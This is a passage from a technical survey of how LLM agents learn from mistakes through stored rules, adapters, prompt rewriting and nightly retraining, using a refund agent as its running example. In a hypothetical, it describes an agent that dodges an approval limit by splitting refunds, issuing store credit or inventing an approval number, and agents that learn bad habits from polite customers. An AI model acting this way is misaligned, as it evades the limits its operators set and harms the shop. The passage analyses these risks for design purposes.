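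An agent can also store the correction itself instead of a general rule. *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair* (Vo, Chu and colleagues, 2026) does this for database queries with a system called MERIT. When the model writes a wrong query, it gets up to seven attempts to repair it. If one succeeds, MERIT stores the last wrong query with a description of the change that fixed it, and shows both to the model when a later question fails in a similar way. If none succeeds, MERIT stores the final attempt as a warning.

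MERIT raised accuracy on Spider, a standard test set, from 66.3% for repair without memory to 69.8%. On BIRD, which has larger and more specialised databases, accuracy rose only from 47.4% to 48.4%, and the interval for that gain starts at zero. MERIT sorts its memories by type of error and by whether the repair worked, but this added little, since a plain search through all past repairs did equally well on Spider and was 0.3 points behind on BIRD. Written reflections on failed attempts reached 51.2% on BIRD, higher than MERIT, so stored corrections aren't always more useful than written lessons.

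MERIT's corrections were most useful for the database they came from. When Vo and colleagues allowed only memories from other databases, accuracy on BIRD fell to 45.7%, lower than with no memory. The system also used about twice as many tokens as repair without memory, and it relied on a perfect check of whether each query was right.

### Why do stored lessons get worse?

Many systems have a model merge and rewrite the accumulated lessons after each batch of runs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that this kind of memory tends to help at first and then deteriorate. In WebShop, a simulated shop, an agent succeeded in 64% of test runs with lessons from 8 example runs, but in 20% with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory.

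The decline occurs even when the examples are correct. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it could already solve without memory, and had it update its memory after each one. After ten rounds, its accuracy on those puzzles had fallen from 100% to about 54%. When the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, accuracy stayed at 100%. Ten repeated runs on 33 puzzles give a steadier estimate, with average accuracy falling from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% with it.

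Zhang and colleagues found that the models merged lessons from unrelated tasks, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted lessons too closely to a narrow set of examples. The first two errors could easily affect the refund rule. Suppose the stored lessons also include a rule to pass suspected card fraud to the security team. A model tidying these lessons might combine the two rules into "escalate sensitive payment issues to staff", which leaves out both the 500-dollar limit and the person to ask.

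To see which part of the updating did the damage, the researchers varied what the model could see and change.

| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Accuracy on puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the original examples and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

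Zhang and colleagues recovered 6.8 points by preventing rewriting and another 20 by hiding the earlier lessons from the model. Old mistakes therefore seem to do most of their harm by influencing the next lesson, though the researchers call rewriting the most damaging single step.

More capable models had the same problem. The researchers tested four models in a coding agent that could freely inspect, revise and delete its own memory. With GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. The paper describes all four as ending at or below their starting level, but Claude Sonnet 5 ended at 48%, 10 points below its peak but 8 points above its score without memory.

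The simplest protection is to keep the original runs. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 54% of tests without memory and in 90% with the original runs in its context. The best system that rewrote runs as lessons reached 85%. But original runs take up far more space, so an agent can't keep adding them to its context for months. A developer could have the agent use short rules, while the log keeps the run each rule came from. If a rule proves faulty, someone can then rewrite it from the original run.

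### Trying to break a rule before storing it

Keeping the evidence doesn't show whether a new rule was right in the first place. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, propose testing each rule before the agent may keep it. Their system writes a candidate rule in four parts: when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect, and how to check that result. It then switches the rule on temporarily and compares the agent's performance with and without it on three groups of cases. For the refund rule, they might be:

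- 8 cases where the rule should help, such as a 650-dollar coat.
- 16 cases that try to catch the rule being too broad, such as a 450-dollar refund, a refund of exactly 500 dollars, and a 900-dollar refund that a manager has already approved.
- 16 cases that the agent already handled correctly, such as address changes.

By default, the system keeps the rule if the average score rises by at least 3 points in the first group, the rule fails in at most 5% of the second group, and the average loss in the third group is at most 1 point. If the rule is useful but fails in an identifiable kind of case, the system narrows the rule's conditions once and tests it again. For example, a rule that sent every refund to a manager would fail on the 450-dollar case, and the system could then add the limit.

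In one run, the system stored only 104 of 380 candidate rules. It rejected another 101 that were useful enough to meet the first condition but failed, on average, in 22.8% of the cases meant to break them. A system that looked only for improvement would have kept those 101 rules.

The most informative results come from removing one part of the system at a time. Without the second group of cases, the share of stored rules that did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and success on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. When a language model judged the rules instead of the executed tests, success was lower still, at 36.7%. The paper also reports large leads over other memory systems, but these are weaker evidence because many of those systems ran on different underlying models.

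Sixteen cases are still a fairly weak test. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a rule has to pass all of them to stay under the 5% limit. A rule that goes wrong in 10% of such cases has about a 19% chance of passing all 16 ($0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$). To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most 5%, a developer would need 59 cases without a failure. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter version of their test that uses confidence bounds, but 16 cases are too few to pass that version at 95% confidence.

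The tests also take a lot of computing. Running 40 cases with and without a rule takes 80 runs, and the system may propose three rules after each episode, so one episode can require up to 240 runs. This could be worthwhile for a refund rule that the agent will use thousands of times. The tests also require realistic cases and a reliable way to check the results, which is easier for refund limits than for complaints.

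A correct rule can go out of date after it is stored, and no test before storage can predict this. Tang and colleagues' system records each rule's failures and stops retrieving the rule after too many. But if the shop raises its limit to 1,000 dollars, the system can catch the outdated rule only if someone has also updated the check that decides what counts as a failure. A safer rule would refer to "the current limit" and have the agent look the number up. *Learning on the Job* requires exact amounts in its rules, which makes them precise but also more likely to go out of date.

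### When is a change to the code a surer fix?

A stored rule only makes the right action more likely. Suppose the rule gets the refund agent to ask a manager about 98% of large refunds, and the agent pays the rest immediately. Out of 1,000 large refunds, about 20 would go out without approval. An approval check in the refund tool would prevent all of these unapproved payments, whether or not the agent found and followed the rule.

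Ray and Goyal found some evidence for this, though in simple programs rather than ordinary language-model agents. In these programs, certain phrases in a rule triggered routines already written in code. Adding rule text raised success from 16.7% to 66.7% on tasks that had a matching routine, but left it at 19.5% on tasks that had none.

*Learning on the Job* also uses code for a check that its designers didn't want to leave to the model. When the agent tries to save a corrected rule that lacks an important value, the software rejects it and lists what is missing. The refund tool could similarly respond to a blocked payment with an instruction to request a manager's approval. The agent would then get the advice when it needs it, without having to search for it. If the tool only blocked the payment, the agent might try the same call again while the customer waited.

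A hard check of this kind is the better fix when code can test the condition and a wrong action would do much more harm than an unnecessary delay. The check also has to cover every way of taking the action. An agent that can't refund 900 dollars at once might make two refunds of 450 dollars, issue store credit through another tool, or invent an approval number. The tool should therefore add up all refunds on the same order and look up the approval in the manager's own records.

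Code can't assess the photo of the laptop, but it can route the claim to a person or to the agent. The shop could require a person to look at the photo for any claim above 200 dollars and leave smaller claims to the agent. Improving the agent's judgement on those smaller claims would still take stored advice or training.

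## Does a lesson last better as text, as an adapter or as a shared weight update?

Training a separate adapter for each mistake has given the best results so far, but mostly on tasks the agent had already failed, and part of its lead came from extra attempts. Text lessons are easier to move to a new model, and in one comparison they beat reinforcement learning on most tasks. These experiments don't show which kind of lesson lasts longest, because the only one that retested old lessons didn't include a text version.

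### The same lesson in different places

Self-Direction, the system that Kansal and colleagues built at Princeton and Meta, comes closest to a controlled comparison. It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task with its original weights, and a checker marks the result.
2. After a failure, the same model reads the run and a coarse label, such as "wrong answer" or "out of steps". It writes up to 24 short examples of how to handle that sort of task, without seeing the correct answer.
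3. The software trains a new adapter on the examples and stores it with the task's description.
4. The agent tries again with the adapter. If it fails, the software unloads the adapter and gives the original model one last attempt.
5. When a later task fails, the software compares its description with the stored ones and can load an existing adapter instead of training another.

After the laptop failure, the examples might show an agent looking up the refund rule, comparing the amount with the limit, and requesting approval. Writing the examples and training the adapter takes about eight minutes on one GPU.

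The main comparison used Qwen3.6-27B on 165 GAIA tasks. The agent solved 64 of them (38.8%) on its first attempt and 92 (55.8%) by the end of the loop. The table shows the share of first-attempt failures that each version fixed. The figures for the adapter alone, the plain retries and the written reflection follow from the reported task counts.

| What the agent had when it tried again | Failures fixed |
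|---|---|
| An adapter for that failure, then one plain retry | 28% |
| An adapter for that failure, without the plain retry | 21% |
| A text file of lessons from all the failures | 18% |
| Nothing, but two plain retries | 18% |
| One adapter trained on all the failures | 15–17% |
| A written reflection on that failure | 11% |
| The least similar adapter in the library | 10% |

Pooling the lessons in one adapter removed the benefit, probably because lessons from unrelated failures interfered with each other and the agent had to apply all of them to every task. Lack of capacity doesn't seem to be the reason, since the shared adapter did slightly worse at rank 64 than at rank 16.

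The comparison with text is harder to judge. Kansal and colleagues report that storing lessons in weights beat putting the same reflections in context by 10.3 points. But seven of the adapter version's 92 successes came from the original model, on a last plain retry after the adapter had failed. Without those seven, the lead falls to about six points, which is the fairer figure if the text version had no such retry.

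Written reflections also fixed fewer failures than retrying with no lesson. The text version may have had fewer attempts, or the reflections may have been a distraction. Either way, it was a weak baseline, and beating it is little evidence of how adapters would compare with good written advice. The reflections came from a model that was told only that it had failed, and small agents wrote mostly poor rules under similar conditions.

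Kansal and colleagues also argue that the lessons don't all fit in the model's context as text. The 101 GAIA failures produced 2,428 examples, or roughly 362,000 tokens, and the context holds about 262,000. That is a good reason not to put every lesson in every prompt. But the lesson from one failure takes only about 3,600 tokens on average, so software that can select one adapter could just as easily select one written lesson.

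### How much of the gain comes from trying again?

Two plain retries raised GAIA success by 10.9 points, most of the 17-point gain. Both versions allow up to three attempts at a task, so the remaining six points are a better estimate of what the adapters added.

On the other tests, the adapters added very little within the session. On Terminal-Bench, the full loop reached 66.3%, compared with 65.3% for plain retries that used a similar number of attempts. On 100 browser tasks, the loop solved 54 and three plain attempts solved 55. On Claw-Eval, where the agent works with simulated email, calendars and business software, the adapters did better at equal numbers of attempts, but not in the averages over three runs, where one pass through the loop solved 73.3% of tasks and three plain attempts solved 73.9%. None of these comparisons includes the resources used to make the adapters.

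A plain retry produces nothing the agent can reuse, so the adapters could still be worth keeping if they work again later. To test this, Kansal and colleagues took 185 earlier failures from GAIA, Terminal-Bench and Claw-Eval and gave the agent each task three more times. Each time, the agent had up to two attempts, either with plain retries or with the stored adapter available.

| Out of 185 earlier failures | Plain retries | Stored adapters |
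|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first return | 42 | 52 |
| Solved at the first two returns | 22 | 40 |
| Solved at all three returns | 18 | 35 |

This is the best evidence that the adapters hold a lesson. Plain retries solved nearly as many tasks the first time, but many of those successes were luck and didn't recur. But most of the adapters' advantage came from GAIA, which accounted for 13 of the 17 additional tasks that the agent solved all three times. Three came from Claw-Eval and one from Terminal-Bench.

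The agent also never retried the tasks with a stored written lesson, so the experiment lacks the comparison that matters most here. Only a test of both methods could show whether the agent misses or ignores a written lesson more often than an adapter fails to work.

On Claw-Eval, the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs rose from 51.6% to 64.6%. This isn't evidence of retention, because each run repeated the whole loop of first attempt, training and retries, and an agent that gets more attempts per run will be more consistent even if it remembers nothing. If it solves a task on 60% of attempts, it has a 22% chance of solving it in all three runs with one attempt per run, and an 82% chance with up to three.

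### Do the adapters help with new tasks?

The clearest test of transfer used GAIA's difficulty levels. Kansal and colleagues trained 28 adapters on failures from the easiest level, stopped training, and gave the agent 86 harder tasks. It solved 35 at first and another nine with the stored adapters, for a total of 44. The original model solved 37 when allowed two attempts. The seven-task difference is small, but the test had a sensible control and used tasks that were not used to train the adapters.

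The other results are weaker. Three adapters from Claw-Eval's operations tasks helped the agent solve three of six workflow tasks that it had failed, but it might have solved some of those on a plain retry.

The researchers also shuffled all 165 GAIA tasks into a stream and let the agent keep only three adapters. Success rose from 36.4% to 52.7%, but that gain again includes plain retries. Across three settings of the selection rule, the agent loaded an adapter from an earlier task after 282 failures, and 41 of those attempts (about 15%) succeeded. A single plain retry in the main GAIA experiment fixed between 10% and 18% of failures, so it isn't clear that the borrowed adapters did better.

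Individual cases are more encouraging. An adapter made for a task that involved counting a researcher's publications later helped the agent count the revisions of a Wikipedia article. Both tasks require going through every page of a long list before counting. The adapter hadn't fixed the original failure, so a developer who kept only the adapters that did would have deleted it.

The selection rule could be a problem for the refund agent, because the software chooses an adapter by comparing task descriptions, and a request for a 450-dollar laptop refund is worded almost exactly like one for 900 dollars. The software would probably load the same adapter for both, so the adapter itself would have to encode the limit.

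A more basic difficulty is that Self-Direction always makes its first attempt with the unchanged model. This protects what the agent already does well, but the agent can repeat an old mistake before the adapter is loaded. A wrong answer on GAIA does no harm, but in the shop the 900 dollars would already be in the customer's account. To prevent this, the shop would have to load the adapter before the first attempt, and then a poorly matched adapter could spoil a case the original model would have handled correctly.

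### Can a rewritten prompt beat reinforcement learning?

Text did much better when researchers put more effort into writing it. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared a method for rewriting prompts with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

GEPA starts with a short prompt and runs it on a few training tasks. A language model reads the runs and the feedback, diagnoses the problems and rewrites the prompt. If the new version scores higher on the same few tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set. It then picks the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one task, so a prompt with one useful idea is kept even if its average is low. When the researchers always revised the prompt with the best average, the gain over four of the tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1.

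Both methods used Qwen3 8B. GRPO trained an adapter with 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100. The scores are for separate test questions.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without revealing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
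| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA's average lead of six points comes almost entirely from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks together, it leads by less than one point. In HotpotQA, the system has to write a second search query after reading the first results, and GEPA's prompt includes instructions for finding what is still missing. Such instructions are easy to put into words. Reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics, which probably depends less on a missing instruction.

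GRPO used only a score for each attempt, while GEPA could use written feedback, such as which requirements an answer had missed. Some of GEPA's advantage may therefore come from better feedback and not from keeping the lesson as text. The advantage may be smaller for a developer who knows only whether each run succeeded.

GRPO's gain of one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 attempts also seems low, and a better-tuned run might have done more. Agrawal and colleagues did try updating all the weights and report a similar result. That run is the closest of these experiments to a larger round of retraining, although it starts from the finished model rather than repeating the training that produced it.

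GEPA made little difference to Ray and Goyal's text-game agents, whose models were similar in size to Qwen3 8B, so its success seems to depend on the task and the feedback as well as the model. Rewriting can also lower scores. When Agrawal and colleagues let GEPA combine parts of different prompts, the IFBench score fell to 28.2, well below the original prompt's score.

The strongest argument for text may be that it still works after a change of model, as the stored banking rules did. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B. Its average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts written specially for it. An adapter trained for Qwen wouldn't fit GPT-4.1 Mini, and Kansal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own system. A team that switches models every few months would have to retrain its adapters each time, from failures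 the new model might not repeat.

### Do rules and training fix different mistakes?

A developer can store lessons both as text and in weights. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a rule soon after a failure and trains an adapter later, while its user is asleep, in a meeting or away from the keyboard. The rule takes effect at once, whereas the training uses reinforcement learning and needs many runs before it can start.

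When an agent both writes rules and trains its weights, its old runs can become misleading training data. Suppose the refund agent pays the 900 dollars, writes a rule about approval and then begins training. The failed run's low score reflects how the agent behaved without the rule, so training on it would push the weights to correct a mistake that the rule may already have fixed. MetaClaw therefore discards runs from before the latest rule.

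Xia and colleagues tested the system on simulated office work, with 934 questions over 44 workdays. Some questions were multiple choice, and others asked the agent to create or edit a file that had to pass every automatic check. The first part of the test covers 30 workdays, and its file tasks have many connected steps. The second part covers 14 workdays, and its file tasks depend more on conventions, such as how to write a date. The full system ran only with the model Kimi-K2.5.

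| Kimi-K2.5 with | Accuracy, first part | Files correct, first part | Accuracy, second part | Files correct, second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Rules | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Rules and an adapter | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

Rules alone nearly doubled the share of correct files in tasks where the main difficulty was knowing the conventions, but made no difference in tasks where the agent had to carry out many steps without a slip. In one task, the agent had to add a record with four fields to a log. It had a rule for how to write the time, but it still left out the list of changes. After training, it filled in all four fields.

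For the refund agent, a rule can supply the 500-dollar limit. If the agent knows the limit but keeps forgetting to wait for the approval number, or puts it in the wrong field, training may help more. A check in the refund tool would help in both cases.

The experiment didn't test the adapter without the rules, so it can't show whether the rules were still necessary after training. The adapter may have learned everything the rules contained. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions also fell slightly during training as the agent became better at working with files. Xia and colleagues warn that the size of the gains may not carry over to real use, because they wrote the simulated workdays themselves.

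### Does the form of the lesson matter more than the place?

Weights can also serve as memory within a single long run. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, TMEM. When the agent's context reaches a set length, the model turns what it has read into questions and answers, trains an adapter on them in a few quick steps, and clears the text. It then has to answer from the adapter.

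Ren and colleagues compared TMEM with summaries and with searching stored text. On LongMemEval-S, which asks about long chat histories, Qwen3-8B scored 41.9 with TMEM, 31.7 with summaries and 29.0 with search. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. TMEM's lead was about one point on searches that combined four questions. On the full version of CL-Bench, which tests learning from supplied material, TMEM beat having no memory by only 0.3 points, or about five questions out of 1,899.

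The adapter's score depended on what the agent wrote into it. With Qwen3-4B on LongMemEval-S, questions and answers scored 41.2, a free-form summary scored 35.4, and the raw text scored 10.4. A summary kept as ordinary text scored 36.5, so moving a summary from text to weights gained nothing on this test, and the advantage came from writing questions and answers instead. On LoCoMo, another test of long conversations, a summary scored higher in the adapter (24.9) than as text (20.7). These results don't include the same questions and answers kept as text, which researchers would need to separate the effect of the format from the effect of storing it in weights.

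TMEM also tests a different ability from the one the shop needs. Its adapter helps the agent remember facts from earlier in the same run, not learn to avoid a mistake, and the next run starts afresh.

### What the experiments compared

Where these experiments tested new cases, they used new questions of a familiar kind. None of them repeated an earlier stage of training with the failures included, so the results can help a developer choose among small fixes but not between a small fix and full retraining.

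| Source | What the experiment compared | Model | Feedback | New cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansal and colleagues | Separate adapters, written lessons, one shared adapter and plain retries | Qwen3.6-27B | Success or failure, with a coarse reason | No, the agent retried tasks it had failed |
| Kansal and colleagues | Stored adapters and plain retries over three returns | Qwen3.6-27B | As above | No, the same tasks came back |
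| Kansal and colleagues | Adapters from easy tasks and a second plain attempt | Qwen3.6-27B | As above | Yes, 86 harder tasks |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Rewritten prompts and reinforcement learning | Qwen3 8B | Scores for both, written comments for the prompts only | Yes, separate questions from the same six tests |
| Xia and colleagues | No adaptation, rules, and rules with an adapter | Kimi-K2.5 (GPT-5.2 without the adapter) | The result of the previous question, and scores from a reward model in training | Yes, later questions in the same simulated job |
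| Ren and colleagues | Facts in an adapter, summaries and searchable text | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | None in the main comparison | Only new questions about material from the same run |

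## What happens when an agent keeps learning from its own use?

An agent can keep improving from its own use if there is a reliable way to select the runs it learns from. Without reliable selection, small models in one long simulation improved for about a week and then lost nearly all their gains. Repeated updates are riskier than single fixes because each version of the agent produces the logs that train the next.

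Suppose the refund agent trains each night on the conversations that seemed to go well. If it pays 900 dollars without approval and the customer thanks it warmly, that run becomes a training example. The next day the agent is slightly more likely to pay without approval, so the new log contains more unapproved payments and more thanks. Good habits can spread the same way if the developer can tell them from bad ones, and three kinds of signal can help with that.

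| Signal | Example from the refund agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checked outcome | A program finds a 900-dollar payment with no approval number | Someone has to write the check, and many tasks have none |
| Explicit correction | A manager writes, "You should have asked me first" | Most people don't bother to write one |
| Implicit reaction | The customer says thanks, repeats the request or goes silent | The customer may be polite, or unable to see the mistake |

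### How does a follow-up message become a training signal?

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on whatever follows each of its actions, such as a user's reply or an error message. The model runs on the developer's server, and the users' own software sends it requests. Each new request contains the reaction to the previous action, so nobody has to rate the action. A separate judge model extracts up to two training signals from the action and the reaction.

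One is a score. The judge votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. Reinforcement learning then makes the whole response more or less likely, even if only part of it was good or bad.

The other signal is a hint, which the judge writes only if the reaction shows how the response should have been different. The manager's complaint might become "get approval before paying refunds above 500 dollars". The system adds this hint to the original prompt and has the same model, now acting as teacher, reassess every token of the response it already gave. For a token $v$, the size of the push is

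$$A_v = w_v \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\log \pi_T(v \mid s, h) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(v \mid s),\; -C,\; C\big)$$

where $h$ is the hint, $s$ is the context so far, $\pi_T$ is the model with the hint and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the model without it. The weight $w_v$ is the probability that the model gave the token without the hint, rescaled over the few tokens in the calculation. The clip keeps any single difference between $-C$ and $C$.

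Suppose the refund agent is about to name a tool, and the probabilities are 70% for the refund tool, 20% for the approval tool and 10% for a message to the customer. With the hint, these become 5%, 90% and 5%, so the log differences are about −2.6, +1.5 and −0.7. With $C = 1$, the value used in the experiments on personal agents, the pushes are −0.7, +0.2 and −0.07. The wrong tool is pushed down more strongly than the right one is pushed up, because the agent was much less likely to choose the right one without the hint.

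This weighting makes habits hard to correct. In the main experiments, the calculation covered only the agent's four most likely tokens, so the hint does not directly reinforce a correct action that starts with any other token. When the judge offers several hints, the system also picks the one that changes the agent's likely tokens least. This speeds up learning (a 32-billion-weight model adapted in 12.5 sessions, compared with 16.1 when the system picked hints at random), but the system could pass over a hint toward an action the agent almost never takes.

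To test the method, Wang and colleagues had a language model play three users who shared some school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework without telltale formatting such as bold text, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None stated these preferences in the first message. The table shows how many sessions an agent with 4 billion weights needed before its first reply suited the user three times in a row.

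| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Text memory (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Text memory (Cognee) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Training beat text memory when the users shared a model, but the methods were practically tied when each user had a separate one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three preferences are related, so learning one helps with the others. A shared model might do worse if its users wanted opposite things from the same task, which these users did not. The preferences were also about style, and a program could check them by counting tokens or looking for warm phrases. Learning when to ask a manager is a different kind of problem, so we can learn little about it from this experiment.

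### Can the developer train without the user's systems?

A developer who wants to practise on a customer's booking system or database usually has no access to it. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, get round this in five steps:

1. Agents in use collect complete runs, including the text that the environment sends back.
2. The model reads these runs one by one and adds general lessons from each to a growing list.
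3. On the developer's server, the model writes a single response to each recorded state from a second set of runs, without seeing the lessons.
4. A frozen copy of the model that does see the lessons gives its own probabilities for each token, and training pulls the model towards them.
5. The developer deploys the new model, which collects the next set of runs.

The procedure is close to Alakuijala and colleagues' training on human-written hints, except that the model writes the hints. It needs no environment because nobody carries out the responses in the third step, but this also means nobody finds out whether they would have worked. If the list contained the false lesson that refunds up to 1,000 dollars need no approval, training would put it into the weights as readily as a true one.

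The experiments used two small text games whose rules the model had to work out. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.5% of the test maps at first, 18.2% with the lessons in its context, and 21.4% after training on them. When trained on raw runs instead, it solved 7.8%. In Frozen Lake, where the player must cross a grid without falling into a hole, a 1.7-billion-parameter model went from 7.3% to 31.1%. It reached only 22.7% with lessons from a larger model, perhaps because they described strategies it couldn't carry out.

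The model improved further with more rounds, and by the third round on Frozen Lake its responses were about 30% shorter. Its score on a separate instruction-following test stayed close to its starting value. The score fell when Dong and colleagues trained the model on text written by the teacher instead of on the model's own responses.

These are good results for such weak models, which had trouble writing useful rules in Ray and Goyal's experiments. But the games made learning unusually easy. Every move produced accurate feedback on whether the player had hit a wall, fallen into a hole or reached the goal, and a round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 runs. Customers give much less feedback, and some of it is wrong.

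### What happens after weeks of nightly updates?

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports the longest test of this problem, with 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. In each life, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights attempts 30 tasks a day. Every night, the software trains an adapter on the attempts a judge accepted, along with recent examples from earlier nights. The agent regularly takes an exam on tasks it never trains on.

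Five judges took turns at deciding what the agent should learn:

- The true outcome, from the benchmark's own check.
- The simulated user's stated verdict, which the software reads without error.
- The agent itself, looking back over its own steps.
- The agent itself, with the user's words as well.
- A separate small model, the "feedback sense", which reads the user's request and reaction but never sees the agent's work. It stays fixed throughout a life.

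Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated shop where exam scores run from 0 to 100 and the smaller model started at about 13. Agents judged by the true outcome averaged 62 after one week and 63 after two. Agents that judged themselves reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 by day 14, and those that also heard from the user fell from 45 to 23 over the same period. Lives without any learning ended at 14. With so few lives in each group, self-judging was not reliably better than no learning.

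Running the agent for longer didn't help. Five of the lives in which the agent judged itself and heard the user continued for a year. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three of the five at zero. One life judged by the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week onwards. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, some meant to protect earlier learning, and the agent's score declined with all of them. Text memories also decay in a similar way when they are repeatedly rewritten, so the problem isn't limited to weights.

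The agent learned a very simple skill, which was to finish a purchase. At the start it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from the true outcome, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. The agents that collapsed had stopped buying. A subtler skill might decay more slowly, or never develop at all.

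The comparison also isn't perfectly fair, because with every judge except the true outcome, the agent got a second try after a bad attempt, and the software then trained on the two attempts with DPO. Some of the decline may therefore come from the training method. Kongsilp acknowledges the difference but didn't test its effect.

### When does "thank you" mean success?

Kongsilp built the feedback sense in three versions. The second sometimes gave failed conversations high scores when the customer was polite, and learning from a few of them damaged the agent. In one case, a shopper wanted loafers in size 6.5, the agent bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it for trying and left. The feedback sense gave this conversation the top score. Three of the five lives with this version learned from between one and three such conversations on the first night, scored between 0 and 3 the next day, and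 never recovered.

The third version first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five lives were at 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the lives with the true outcome, but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Only 2 to 10% of their lessons were failures, so bad lessons can't easily explain the drop. A shortage of lessons may have contributed, since they had about two a day, compared with 20 for the lives with the true outcome. Kongsilp proposes a good test of this, a life with the true outcome but only two lessons a day.

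Across the 97 two-week WebShop lives that learned anything, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower on the final exam (rank correlation −0.81). Excluding the lives judged by the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61. The relationship is partly circular, because an agent that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

The first night gives better evidence because all the lives start at about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop lives with a feedback sense, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or above, and the one that ended lower had never learned from anything. Early lessons have a large influence because there are few of them.

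Customers in WebShop knew whether they had got the right product, whereas customers in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, can see only the conversation, not the database. The feedback sense identified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it chose as lessons were failures for which the customer had sincerely thanked the agent. One customer wanted all their upcoming flights cancelled and thanked the agent although it hadn't done this. After 30 days, the exam scores of the agents with 1.7 billion weights had fallen from 23% to 4%.

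Scores also fell, from 23% to 13%, for agents of the same size that learned from the true outcome. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, where they improved, but they got worse on retail tasks and on a telecom domain they never practised. Each group had only three lives, and there were none without learning, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The clearest difference between the groups was on airline tasks, where agents that learned from the true outcome ended at 35% and those that learned from customers' reactions ended at 2%.

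The refund agent's customer can't see the mistake either. The money arrives, and only the shop's own records show that no manager approved it.

### What can developers learn from real users' logs?

All of Kongsilp's users were simulated, and real users are harder to learn from. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, had a language model assess the first feedback on each task in two sets of logs. The feedback was rated fully usable in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but only 50.4% with real users. The gap hardly changed after they matched the tasks by type. Experiments with simulated users may therefore make learning from feedback look much easier than it is.

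SLIFT splits each message into parts and treats each part according to how it relates to the original task. For the refund agent, "this needed a manager's approval" is a fix that every correct response must follow, so it is used to train an adapter that changes the agent's default behaviour. "Could you explain it more briefly?" is a preference that suits some cases, so it is used to train a second adapter, which reads the first one's response and decides whether to suggest a change. "Where is my other parcel?" is a new request and contains no information about how to handle the refund.

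On MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 49.2 to 55.9, while ordinary DPO and supervised fine-tuning lowered it slightly. The gains from real logs were smaller. A 14-billion-parameter model improved by 3.8 points on an instruction-following test, but by only about one point in comparisons with the original responses to real users' requests. The second adapter also needed examples of responses to leave unchanged. Without them, the instruction-following score fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

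UNO, the system in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), separates lessons by topic. It turns feedback into rules, groups similar requests and rules, and has the model predict each group's rules without seeing the feedback. If the predictions are close to the actual rules, UNO trains an adapter to answer such requests directly, and uses it only if it passes a test. If either check fails, UNO treats the feedback as risky and trains an adapter that only criticises the model's draft.

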